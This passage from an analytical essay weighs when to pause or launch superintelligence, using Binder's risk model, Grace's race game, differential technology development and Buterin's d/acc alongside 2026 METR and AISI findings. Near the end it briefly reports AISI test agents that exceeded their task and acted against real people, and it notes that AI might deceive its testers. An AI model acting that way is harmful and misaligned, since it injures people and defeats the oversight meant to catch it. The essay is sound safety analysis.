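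When lasting survival is impossible, $S$ and $\Delta S$ are both zero and only Ord's loss remains. That loss can be much more than a year if acceleration moves the world from a fairly safe level of technology to a permanently dangerous one. Humanity can expect to last 2,000 years at a constant hazard rate of 0.05 percent a year, but only 100 years at 1 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that acceleration can shorten humanity's life expectancy like this even though cumulative risk is infinite in both cases. Someone who thinks the time of perils will never end therefore has a good reason to want humanity to stay at the safer level for as long as possible.

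## Deciding how long to wait before one dangerous step

Growth models cover technology as a whole, but most of the argument about AI concerns one step, the launch of superintelligence, which people could delay while other progress continues. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but it also leaves humanity exposed for longer to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence could prevent. Binder's 2021 model of AGI deployment is the simplest way to weigh the risk of launching against the risk of waiting.

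### When to stop waiting

Let $b$ be background risk per year, and let $p$ be the chance that a launch would end in existential catastrophe. Humanity gets through $T$ years of waiting with probability $e^{-bT}$, and then has to get through the launch. If a successful launch ends background risk, the chance of lasting survival is

$$S(T) = e^{-bT}\,\bigl(1-p(T)\bigr).$$

Binder supposes that safety work makes $p$ fall at a constant rate $k$, so that $p(T) = p_0 e^{-kT}$. Waiting a little longer then lowers the launch risk by $kp$ per year. It also adds background risk of $b$ per year, but this only matters if the launch would have gone well, which has probability $1-p$. The gain and the loss are equal when

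$$kp = b(1-p), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p = \frac{b}{b+k}.$$

It is better to wait until the launch risk falls below this level, and then launch. The same rule gave the earlier 38-year wait, with background risk in place of the death rate in Bostrom's formula.

Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent today. With $k$ at 10 percent and $b$ at 0.1 percent, the threshold is about 1 percent and the wait is 30 years. With $b$ at 1 percent, the threshold is 9 percent and the wait is 8 years. The table gives other cases with the same starting risk. Since $k$ is a continuous rate, the remaining risk falls by about 9.5 percent in a year when $k$ is 10 percent.

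| Safety progress, $k$ | Background risk, $b$ | Launch once risk is below | Wait | Chance of lasting survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.1% | 79 years | 84% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | None | 80% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 30 years | 96% |
| 10% | 1% | 9.1% | 8 years | 84% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 9 years | 99% |
| 50% | 1% | 2.0% | 5 years | 94% |

Missing the best launch date by some years lowers the chance of survival only slightly. In the 30-year case, launching after either 20 or 50 years gives a 95 percent chance of survival, about one percentage point below the best possible. Launching immediately gives an 80 percent chance.

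Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few percent. In this model, humanity should eventually accept even a very dangerous launch, because a permanent background risk makes extinction certain in the end.

Some of the simplifications matter. Only the part of background risk that superintelligence would remove belongs in $b$, since people face the rest either way. Binder also treats every successful launch as equally good and ignores futures that contain vast suffering. The threshold is based only on the next moment, so if safety research were stuck for ten years and then had a breakthrough, the rule could lead to a launch during those ten years even though waiting for the breakthrough would be better.

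### How much safety a year has to buy

Rearranging the condition shows what someone has to believe in order to favour waiting:

$$k > \frac{b(1-p)}{p}.$$

| Risk of launching now | Minimum $k$ if $b$ is 0.1% | Minimum $k$ if $b$ is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 19% |
| 1% | 9.9% | 99% |

A longtermist who puts the launch risk at 20 percent and background risk at 0.1 percent needs only a very small $k$ to justify a year's delay. Suppose they think the delay has a 1 in 20 chance of giving a $k$ of 10 percent and would otherwise bring no progress. Their average $k$ is 0.5 percent, which is still enough to justify the delay.

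With these figures, someone who wants to launch sooner can't rely on the argument that delay would probably add little safety. They have to argue that the launch is already fairly safe, that background risk is high, or that delay would make the launch more dangerous (a negative $k$). Barnett doubts the value of delay, but he also argues that the launch is fairly safe, because he thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction directly. If the launch risk is 1 percent, a $k$ of 5 percent is too low to justify waiting, but it would be more than enough if the risk were 20 percent.

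### Learning from use

Barnett expects a low $k$ because of how earlier technologies became safer. Planes, cars, lifts, electrical systems and anaesthesia improved because many people used them, which revealed problems that engineers fixed in the next version. Thinking about them for longer in advance, or testing them only in laboratories, would have achieved much less. He expects AI to become safer in the same way, and points out that language models have become better at doing what users want and at keeping to their safety guidelines.

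This is good evidence about how technologies usually become safe. But people could make these technologies safer because the accidents were small enough to learn from. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence is an existential catastrophe, nobody will be able to fix the next version. Barnett's examples therefore apply to superintelligence only if weaker AI systems fail in the same ways, so that people can correct the faults while they are still survivable.

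The argument also counts against some delays more than others. A ban on using AI would stop people learning from it, while a ban on training more powerful models would let them keep learning from the existing ones. If safety comes from years of experience with each generation of models, a longer gap between generations would give people more of that experience before the next one. A commenter on Barnett's essay similarly argued that people find it harder to adapt when change is very quick.

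### Working on the real system

Researchers may also have trouble making a system safe before it exists. They can study its weaker predecessors, but they don't know which algorithms the final system will use. This is one reason Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", just after AGI arrives.

If the windfall is anywhere near as large as in his five-year scenario, people who can delay AI for only a year should use that year after AGI arrives. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, generally favours taking a slowdown seriously, but also accepts that anyone with a limited ability to slow AI might do better to save it for later.

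Bostrom concluded that existing people should want only a brief pause at that point. For a longtermist, the length of the pause depends on background risk. Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent when AGI arrives and then falls at the rates in that scenario, quickly at first and then slowly. If background risk is 1 percent a year, Binder's rule recommends a pause of 1.3 years, just long enough to get the benefit of the rapid decline. If background risk is 0.1 percent a year, the rule recommends about 33 years, most of it spent on slow research that Bostrom's existing people would not live long enough to wait for.

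The windfall could be smaller than Bostrom assumes, because a system that can deceive the people testing it could make the work harder at the stage when he expects it to become easier.

### What builds up during a pause

A hardware overhang could make AI jump in ability when a pause ends, and unused algorithms could add to the jump. Bostrom thinks this could be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems. In the extreme case, the pause would last until someone could run a superintelligence on ordinary consumer hardware, and nobody could control who built one.

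Suppose that a five-year pause with $k$ at 10 percent lowers the launch risk from 20 to 12 percent, but the jump afterwards raises that risk by half, to 18 percent. The result is the same as if safety had improved by only 1.9 percent a year. That is enough to justify the pause if background risk is 0.1 percent, but not if it is 1 percent. If the jump instead doubles the launch risk to 24 percent, the pause is worse than launching immediately.

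Grace describes how the same reasoning could favour going faster now. If the money available for hardware grows by a fixed amount each year, spending it early means slower progress later. The dangerous system would arrive on the same date, but researchers would have more years to study systems almost as advanced. She is unsure whether this is right and knows of no decisive analysis. A pause that also limited chip production would leave less hardware unused, though it would need much wider enforcement.

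### Rivals who do not stop

If one developer pauses alone, another may launch instead. Grace quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. On that view, a pause by one developer delays the launch by two years at most, and whoever launches then may be less careful.

Whether this is a reason to race depends on how dangerous the launch is. Grace illustrates this with a simple two-player game. A player who builds AI loses 1 unit. If either player builds it, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which each player loses 10. If there is no disaster and only one player has built it, that player takes 10 from the other. The table shows your expected payoff.

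| | Rival waits | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by doing what the rival does. Both are better off if neither builds, and in that case neither has a reason to start. If the chance of disaster were below 45 percent, each would want to build regardless of what the other did, as in an ordinary arms race. If it were above 90 percent, neither would ever want to build.

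Grace made up these payoffs and notes that extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as paying for the research. If disaster means losing 1,000 units instead of 10, which is closer to how a longtermist sees it, starting a race is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 0.9 percent. The larger loss doesn't affect the decision to join a race that the rival has already begun, which is still worthwhile if the chance is below 90 percent, because in this game a second builder adds no danger.

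In reality a second builder probably does add danger, since each then has less time for safety work. In Grace's more detailed model, each side can divide its effort between speed and safety, and some of one side's safety work can help the other. In one example, the rival puts all its effort into speed and might use a victory badly, while an unaligned AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom. The other side's best choice is to put all its effort into safety, even though it will certainly lose the race. Half of its safety work helps the rival, and a win by a fairly safe rival is better than an unsafe win of its own. With other inputs, racing is better. Grace concludes only that the answer is much less obvious than people assume.

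Binder's model also implies that a government may launch too early if it considers the risk to itself rather than to humanity. A government that fears nuclear war might put its own yearly risk at 1 percent when the yearly risk of human extinction is 0.1 percent. With $k$ at 10 percent, it would launch once the launch risk fell to 9 percent, while humanity should wait until it fell to 1 percent. If a new safety technique cuts the launch risk from 12 to 8 percent, this government launches at once. Binder warned that spreading safety techniques could backfire in this way. In the model, though, the government would have launched within three years anyway, at a risk of 9 percent. The technique does harm only if something, such as a treaty, would have stopped the government during those three years.

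### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. Several would slow safety progress. Regulators might introduce rules that keep safety staff busy with paperwork without reducing the real risks. People might decide that an early pause had been pointless and refuse another when it would help. AI companies might become defensive and sideline the researchers who had warned them.

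Other failures would make the eventual launch more dangerous. Work could move to secret projects or less cooperative countries. If the pause exempted national security, work could move into the military, which would be less open and perhaps less competent at safety research. A pause could also raise background risk, because AI systems already in use would stay dangerous for longer, a recession could make countries more hostile, and governments could fight over accusations of cheating. Bostrom also worries that enforcement could push the world towards totalitarianism or that a temporary ban could become permanent, which would matter even if the launch itself became safer.

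He doesn't say how likely these failures are, only that many are quite plausible. Even a fairly modest chance of failure can make a pause not worth having. Suppose a five-year moratorium would normally cut the launch risk from 20 to 12 percent, but might instead let a careless developer take the lead and launch at a risk of 40 percent. The moratorium is worthwhile only if the chance of that happening is below about 29 percent.

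Much also depends on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. At the rates he assumes, a six-month lead used just after AGI arrives would cut a 20 percent risk to about 13 percent. But he thinks the leaders are at most a few months ahead, and that it is unclear who they are. A government moratorium could last longer, but would carry more danger of bureaucracy or military control. An international one could cover the rivals too, but would need inspectors with real power. Between these he suggests a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors check that the biggest computing centres are idle.

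Some items on the list are objections to campaigning for a pause, and others are objections to pausing at the wrong time. Bostrom allows that a failed campaign could do some good, for instance if it led to more money for safety research as a compromise. So the list is a strong argument for asking which pause someone has in mind, but a weaker one against pausing at all.

### What people could do with the time

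Grace thinks that even a year or two of delay could be very valuable. Safety and policy research would continue, and each extra year gives humanity eight billion more person-years, only a tiny share of which must be spent on something useful. Relations between countries also change, so governments that cannot agree this year might agree next year. Public opinion can change even faster, as it did in February 2020 as the pandemic spread, and after a year's delay people might be willing to allow several more.

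She gives reasons to expect a positive $k$, but no figure for it. The eight billion person-years would also include the work of people trying to make AI more powerful, unless the pause stopped them. Political change can hurt as well as help, since governments that could have agreed this year might be enemies by next year.

Grace is more convincing when she argues that a long delay is possible. Worries about safety or ethics have slowed many valuable technologies, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering. In the 1970s, researchers learning to combine DNA from different organisms agreed to a moratorium, which was followed by lasting guidelines. Countries with very different cultures have mostly avoided cloning humans or editing human genes, without any explicit agreement that Grace knows of. These slowdowns have often lasted much longer than a year or two.

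One of her examples also shows that a delay can last for decades without much obvious benefit. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterial infection, from the 1970s until the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace uses the ban to show that economic pressure does not always prevail. To apply Binder's model, we would also need to know how much safer the vaccines became during the ban.

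The same gap appears when she answers the worry that regulators don't understand AI. She thinks clumsy rules still slow things down, since it is easier to obstruct something than to make it work. She and Bostrom could both be right, because his complaint about safety theatre is that such rules might slow AI without making it safer.

### What the recent record shows

AI has advanced very quickly in 2025 and 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by how long people take to do the tasks that models can complete. It earlier found that this length doubled about every four months, which is eightfold growth in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks.

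Models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures, but says the acceleration may be smaller for tasks whose answers are hard to check.

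This matters for $k$ because designing tests and judging arguments are a large part of safety research. If AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, safety falls behind. Suppose that superintelligence is four years away at the old pace, that launching it now would carry a 20 percent risk, and that safety research reduces this risk at a rate of 10 percent a year. The risk would fall to 13 percent by the time superintelligence arrived. If capabilities advance twice as fast and safety research doesn't speed up, superintelligence would arrive in two years, and the risk would be 16 percent.

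METR estimates that AI capabilities at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). AI itself probably accounts for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

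Mowshowitz thinks AI could be improving itself with little human help in less than a year. Davidson (2026) is more cautious in *Updates from METR report*. He now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he did before, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. Better AI provides more research labour, but experiments also need computing power, and a shortage of it could slow research down. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times faster, which he thinks the world could not handle.

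There is also evidence that AI is less useful in practice than its test results suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. The growth rate in METR's measurements looks more reliable than the lengths themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but the lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

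If Naam is right, people have more time before the dangerous step than the forecasts imply, even without a pause, so the decision is less urgent. But Naam's argument and METR's figures are both about capabilities, so we can't use them to estimate how much safer an extra year would make the launch.

OpenAI hopes that automation will speed up safety research too. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) said that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher, but that this does not necessarily make rapid self-improvement a good idea. If automation raised $k$ from 10 to 20 percent, the 30-year wait in Binder's model would shrink to about 18.5 years, and the risk at launch would halve. That would be a reason to do the waiting after such tools exist, as Bostrom suggests, and to use them largely for safety work.

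OpenAI published more figures in November, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In October its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. These figures make a large increase in the amount of safety research plausible. But completing more tasks does not necessarily reduce risk, and the tasks that agents are worst at could be the ones that limit progress on safety.

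The evidence on safety itself is less encouraging. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that developers still cannot guarantee that AI systems will behave as intended. Many of the properties that help people catch misbehaving systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI had also said in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that capabilities were outpacing several of the practices used to manage risk.

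Someone who favours delay can reasonably take this as a sign that safety is falling behind at the present pace. It is weaker evidence that a delay would help, because the institute has seen oversight become harder as models became more capable but has not seen what happens when capabilities stay fixed and researchers keep working. A pause on more capable models might stop the decline, but $k$ depends on how much researchers could then improve safety.

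Current models may not be very dangerous yet. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, although those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Both the $p$ in Binder's model and any estimate of how fast it will fall are therefore forecasts about systems that nobody has tested.

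The institute has also paused some of its own tests. In August 2026, it reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people, and it stopped its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how, by 1 October, staff had tightened the agents' internet access, set up monitoring during the tests and reconsidered the tests' design, and most testing could resume.

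This pause apparently improved safety within a couple of months. But the institute knew what had gone wrong, had a list of repairs, and could stop the tests on its own authority. People pausing before superintelligence might have none of these advantages. The episode also gives Barnett some support, because the institute found the problem by running the agents.

Researchers could estimate $k$ more directly by keeping one model fixed for a year while safety teams work on it, then comparing its failure rates at the start and end of the year on tests the teams had not seen. A drop from 20 to 18 percent would suggest a $k$ of about 10 percent for those failures. Researchers would still need a further argument to show that the risk of an existential catastrophe falls at the same rate.

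## Choosing which technologies to speed up and which to slow

A pause gives people time to prepare for a dangerous step. They can also prepare through differential technological development, which changes the order in which technologies arrive. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. The order was decisive in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, where technology advanced faster than protections that improved only with the passage of time.

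In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg sees no strong reason why long sea voyages had to begin before anyone had vaccines or antibiotics. He thinks the New World would have escaped its massive pandemics if the medicines had come first.

### From Bostrom's idea to a method

In 2002, Bostrom advised slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He later proposed the technology completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability technology could provide. If the conjecture is true, nobody can prevent a dangerous technology forever, but people may still be able to develop protection against it first. Bostrom applied this thinking to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

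In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) tried to make the idea usable for governments and research funders. They distinguish technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it. The examples below are mostly Sandberg's.

| Kind of technology | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Creates a danger or makes one worse | Engineering viruses to spread more easily |
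| Safety | Changes the dangerous technology itself | Locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons |
| Defensive | Reduces the harm and leaves the technology as it is | Seat belts |
| Substitute | Gives the same benefit with less risk | Solar power instead of coal |

The claims in *Differential technology development* became more modest over time. The original 2022 text proposed a principle and said it could be useful even after a harmful technology had spread widely. The 2023 revision called it "one lens" for finding options that people should then consider more broadly. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), also changed the name. All three versions say only that it is sometimes possible to foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, so each case needs its own assessment, which can follow four questions.

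1. How would the protective technology reduce the danger?
2. Can anyone change which technology comes first?
3. What else would the effort speed up or slow down?
4. Is the gain larger than the gain from speeding up or slowing down everything?

Sandberg is most hopeful about protective technologies that act directly on the problem, build on something that already works, and have effects that are easy to measure. Even a direct fix can fail if it comes late. The American military, for example, resented the locks on its nuclear weapons, took years to install them properly, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

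### Detecting pathogens before they are easy to engineer

Suppose that in ten years it will be easy to engineer a pandemic pathogen, and that a worldwide system for detecting new pathogens is 20 years away. Engineered pathogens carry an existential risk of 0.2 percent a year until the system is running and 0.05 percent a year afterward. In year 50, a better technology ends the danger. The world spends ten years at the higher risk and 30 at the lower one, which adds up to 3.5 percent.

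| Change | Engineering is easy | Detection works | Danger ends | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 50 | 3.5% |
| Detection ten years sooner | Year 10 | Year 10 | Year 50 | 2.0% |
| Engineering ten years later | Year 20 | Year 20 | Year 50 | 1.5% |
| Everything ten years sooner | Now | Year 10 | Year 40 | 3.5% |
| Everything at double speed | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 25 | 1.75% |
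| Everything at half speed | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 100 | 7.0% |

Bringing everything forward by ten years does not change the risk, because the world both enters and leaves the danger ten years sooner. Doubling the speed of all progress helps slightly more than bringing detection forward, but it would be a far larger undertaking, and the benefit would shrink if faster work also caused more accidents.

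Delaying engineering looks best in the table but is probably the hardest to achieve. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can impose and enforce the ban. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor. Biotechnology is becoming cheaper and harder to monitor, partly because AI and laboratory automation let less skilled people do more.

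Work on detection could also help people who want to engineer pathogens, by making tools for reading and handling DNA cheaper. If the programme brought easy engineering forward by four years, the total risk would be 2.8 percent, still lower than if nothing were done. In this example the programme is worthwhile unless it brings easy engineering forward by more than seven and a half years.

Detecting a virus protects people only if they respond to it. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, imagines such a response in *d/acc* (2025). In his story, set in 2042, scientists sequence a new virus within days, pocket air testers get an update to recognise it, and many people who test positive stay at home. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If filtered air halves that to 1.5, and 60 percent of infected people stay at home before infecting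 anyone, the average falls to 0.6 and the outbreak dies out. Without the filters, the average would be 1.2 and the outbreak would keep growing.

Filters would also reduce ordinary respiratory infections, so the money would not be wasted if engineered pathogens turned out to be less dangerous than expected.

### When one technology brings another with it

Two technologies are coupled when work on one brings the other closer. Bostrom's main example in *Superintelligence* is brain emulation, copying a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists reasons to want emulation before other kinds of advanced AI. People understand human minds better than other AI minds, and the copies might inherit human values. But research on emulation might first produce AI that borrows some of the brain's methods without its values. Even if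 emulation succeeded, a second transition, to more advanced AI, might still follow.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that going straight to AI carries a 20 percent risk, while emulation carries an 8 percent risk and the later move to AI another 10 percent, for a total of about 17 percent. Developing emulation first is then slightly safer. But suppose also that work on emulation might instead lead to brain-inspired AI, with a 40 percent risk. If the chance of that is more than about 12 percent, pursuing emulation is riskier than going straight to AI.

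Spillovers can also be good, and the good ones are easy to miss. Bostrom thinks faster computer hardware is probably bad for the long-term future, because it brings AI sooner and lets people build it with less understanding. But better hardware also made the internet possible, which helped people who worry about AI find one another. Bostrom replies that existing hardware is probably good enough for that. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in the reading guide, answers that people could have said the same about machines in the 1800s. Nobody then could have listed the uses of later machines, which is a fair reason to distrust long chains of predicted side effects.

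### Whether AI safety can get ahead of AI capability

For AI, the most obvious protective technology is a reliable method of giving AI systems safe goals. Sandberg says disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before such a method. But safety research can also make AI more capable. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it easier to control and more useful to customers, which attracts money for the next model.

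Suppose the launch risk falls from $p_0$ at a rate $k$ for the $T$ years until AGI arrives, and developers launch it immediately. A research programme speeds up safety work by a fraction $s$ and capability work by a fraction $c$. The risk at launch is then

$$p_0\,\exp\!\left(-kT\,\frac{1+s}{1+c}\right),$$

so the programme lowers the risk only if $s$ is larger than $c$.

With a starting risk of 20 percent, a $k$ of 10 percent and AGI ten years away, the risk at launch would be 7.4 percent without the programme. If the programme speeds up safety by 20 percent and capability by 5 percent, the risk falls to 6.4 percent. If it speeds up safety by the same 20 percent but capability by 30 percent, the risk rises to 7.9 percent.

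One longtermist may think that most safety work has little effect on capability, and want to fund as much of it as possible. Another may think the two are nearly the same research, so that $s$ and $c$ are about equal. The second would then expect differential development within AI to achieve very little, leaving a choice between speeding up both and slowing down both. The formula leaves out the possibility that developers could pause after AGI arrived, as Bostrom recommends, and continue safety work while capability stayed the same.

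### AI as the protective technology

Some people who accept differential development conclude that AI should come sooner. As Sandberg describes their argument, a safe superintelligence could detect and solve problems with biotechnology, nanotechnology and almost everything else, so the world should have it before those technologies mature.

Suppose that AI and advanced nanotechnology each carry a 10 percent risk, and that a safe superintelligence would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 1 percent. Humanity would then have an 89 percent chance of surviving both if AI comes first, and an 81 percent chance if nanotechnology does. Developing nanotechnology first would be better only if the extra time reduced AI's own risk to below 1 percent.

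This is a good argument if another very dangerous technology is about to arrive. But if advanced nanotechnology is a century away, people can spend decades on AI safety and still develop AI first. Sandberg also warns that even a superintelligence might be unable to handle some risks, and that its existence could create new ones. He describes the argument as widely debated, which seems right, since it depends on how dangerous AI is compared with the things it might protect us from.

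### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin's essay "My techno-optimism", published in late November 2023, proposed defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", which means building technologies that favour defence over attack and do not depend on concentrating power. It focuses mainly on defence against physical attacks, disease, hacking and misinformation. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a similarly titled manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

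Both technology enthusiasts and people worried about AI found much to like in Buterin's proposal for defensive technology. *Beyond Defensive Technology* points out that he puts more weight than Bostrom on speeding up defence and less on slowing down dangerous technology. That emphasis makes the proposal easier to agree with, because few people object to better vaccines, but it also plays down the question the two groups disagree about most, which is whether to slow dangerous technology.

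Buterin says the most compelling criticism came from the AI safety community. It holds that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there may be too little time to build the defences, so people will also have to slow down the dangerous technology. He responds with two proposals in his 2025 update.

He would start with legal liability for harm done with AI. One version would also cover the owners of any equipment that an AI took over while causing a catastrophe, which would give everyone from laboratories to data centres a reason to improve their security. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, and the signatures would authorise either all of the chips or none. He thinks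 a year of preparation in an emergency could be worth a hundred years of complacency.

The all-or-nothing design makes it hard for a government to exempt its own military, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. But a pause would also switch off AI that people were using to find software flaws or design vaccines, just when they needed it. Buterin accepts that the pause could only be temporary, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today.

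Buterin is more optimistic about defence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario in which AI systems take over the world. He objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. The objection is reasonable, but he says himself that his arguments are stronger if AI takes longer to arrive. If the leading AI improves in months and hospitals replace their computers every ten years, the scenario's assumption about defences may not be far wrong.

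Work on defensive technology has made some progress. In January 2025 Buterin cited open-source vaccines, growing interest in clean indoor air, and the success of Community Notes, which lets users of a social network add corrections to posts. The start-up investor Entrepreneur First has a defensive acceleration programme. According to 80,000 Hours, it pays people's living expenses for 12 weeks while they look for co-founders and ideas, in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in their company.

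To judge whether defence is gaining on attack, we could measure how long a new pathogen spreads before anyone detects it, or compare how long hospitals take to repair a known software flaw with how long attackers take to exploit it. These measures would be more useful than a count of companies or projects, which would not show whether defence is gaining.

### Tools and agents

To avoid superintelligent systems that act on their own, Buterin wants people to build AI as a tool that extends human abilities and responds to what its user wants. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, call deciding between tools and autonomous agents a "false choice". They work at Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy.

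They compare two ways of cleaning a room. A person with a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, so human effort limits how much cleaning gets done, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They expect the same to be true of almost every job, and so predict that companies that build full agents will outcompete companies that build tools.

Their essay is about jobs, but the argument is also a problem for a plan that relies on safe tools. The robots are valuable because nobody has to watch them, which is also why nobody may notice when they do something harmful. If usefulness and danger both come from autonomy, people cannot speed up one and slow down the other.

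This does not prove the two are inseparable. An agent can be autonomous and still have good goals, and a monitor that checks a thousand robots at once could preserve most of the savings. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago also expects a large market for AI that helps people keep up with automation, because workers will pay to stay employed, though he adds that this market could disappear once too many of them have lost their incomes. Barnett and colleagues are probably right that tools alone won't satisfy demand forever, but even ten more years in which most AI systems were tools would give people time to build defences.

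### When openness helps the attacker

The offence-defence balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending. Some technologies are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether a missile that shoots down other missiles is really different from a missile. A country that no longer fears retaliation because it has such a defence may be more willing to attack.

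Publishing a technology gives it to both attackers and defenders, so the result depends on who can make better use of it. Suppose researchers publish a software flaw together with a patch, and 95 percent of 10,000 organisations install the patch that day. The other 500 are still exposed, which is enough for a thief who needs to get into one laboratory but probably too few for someone who wants to shut down most of the economy.

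Publishing a vaccine design helps defenders, because factories everywhere can make the vaccine and outsiders can check it. But a published recipe for a virus helps attackers, who need to succeed only once, while the vaccine has to reach billions of people. A general AI model could help with both, and nobody can release only the part that helps defenders, so two people who both want defenders to win can disagree about whether companies should release their models. Buterin worries more than most about closed technology, because he thinks the people in control are often the source of the danger.

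Some people are reassured that the balance between attackers and defenders has stayed fairly stable through great changes in technology, perhaps because attackers usually have something of their own to defend. A person or an AI system that did not mind losing everything would be an exception.

### Whether anyone can change the order

Barnett and colleagues reject differential development on more basic grounds, arguing that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. Inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult both found the modern process for making aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and two men filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies that had no contact with one another also developed many of the same things. The Aztecs and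 the Spanish both had irrigation, currency and professional armies.

Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use wheels for transport. He also points to renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. Sandberg explains that the price of a solar panel falls by about 20 percent each time the total number sold doubles, so ten doublings cut the price by almost 90 percent. Early buyers therefore bring forward the date when everyone else wants solar power too.

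Simultaneous invention shows that an invention rarely depends on one inventor, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when governments put billions into a whole field. Renewable energy is good evidence that such spending can change the order in which technologies arrive, though Drago admits that climate change left decades to develop a substitute and AI may not.

Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power was easy to restrict because countries had other sources of energy, whereas nothing could replace nuclear weapons. They think no country will give up a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. This is a strong argument against permanent bans on AI, and Sandberg's review of past bans partly supports it. But Barnett and colleagues concede that delay may be possible, which is all that differential development needs. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* adds that humanity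 may become better coordinated, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose its path.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett raises a separate objection to slowing technology, which is that society usually regulates it too much. He finds it hard to name a technology that is clearly underregulated, and he expects campaigns for AI regulation to make this worse. Someone worried about pandemics might suggest mail-order DNA as an example, since Sandberg warns that malicious buyers could use it to obtain dangerous material. Barnett's view is still compatible with paying for better defences, which requires no restrictions.

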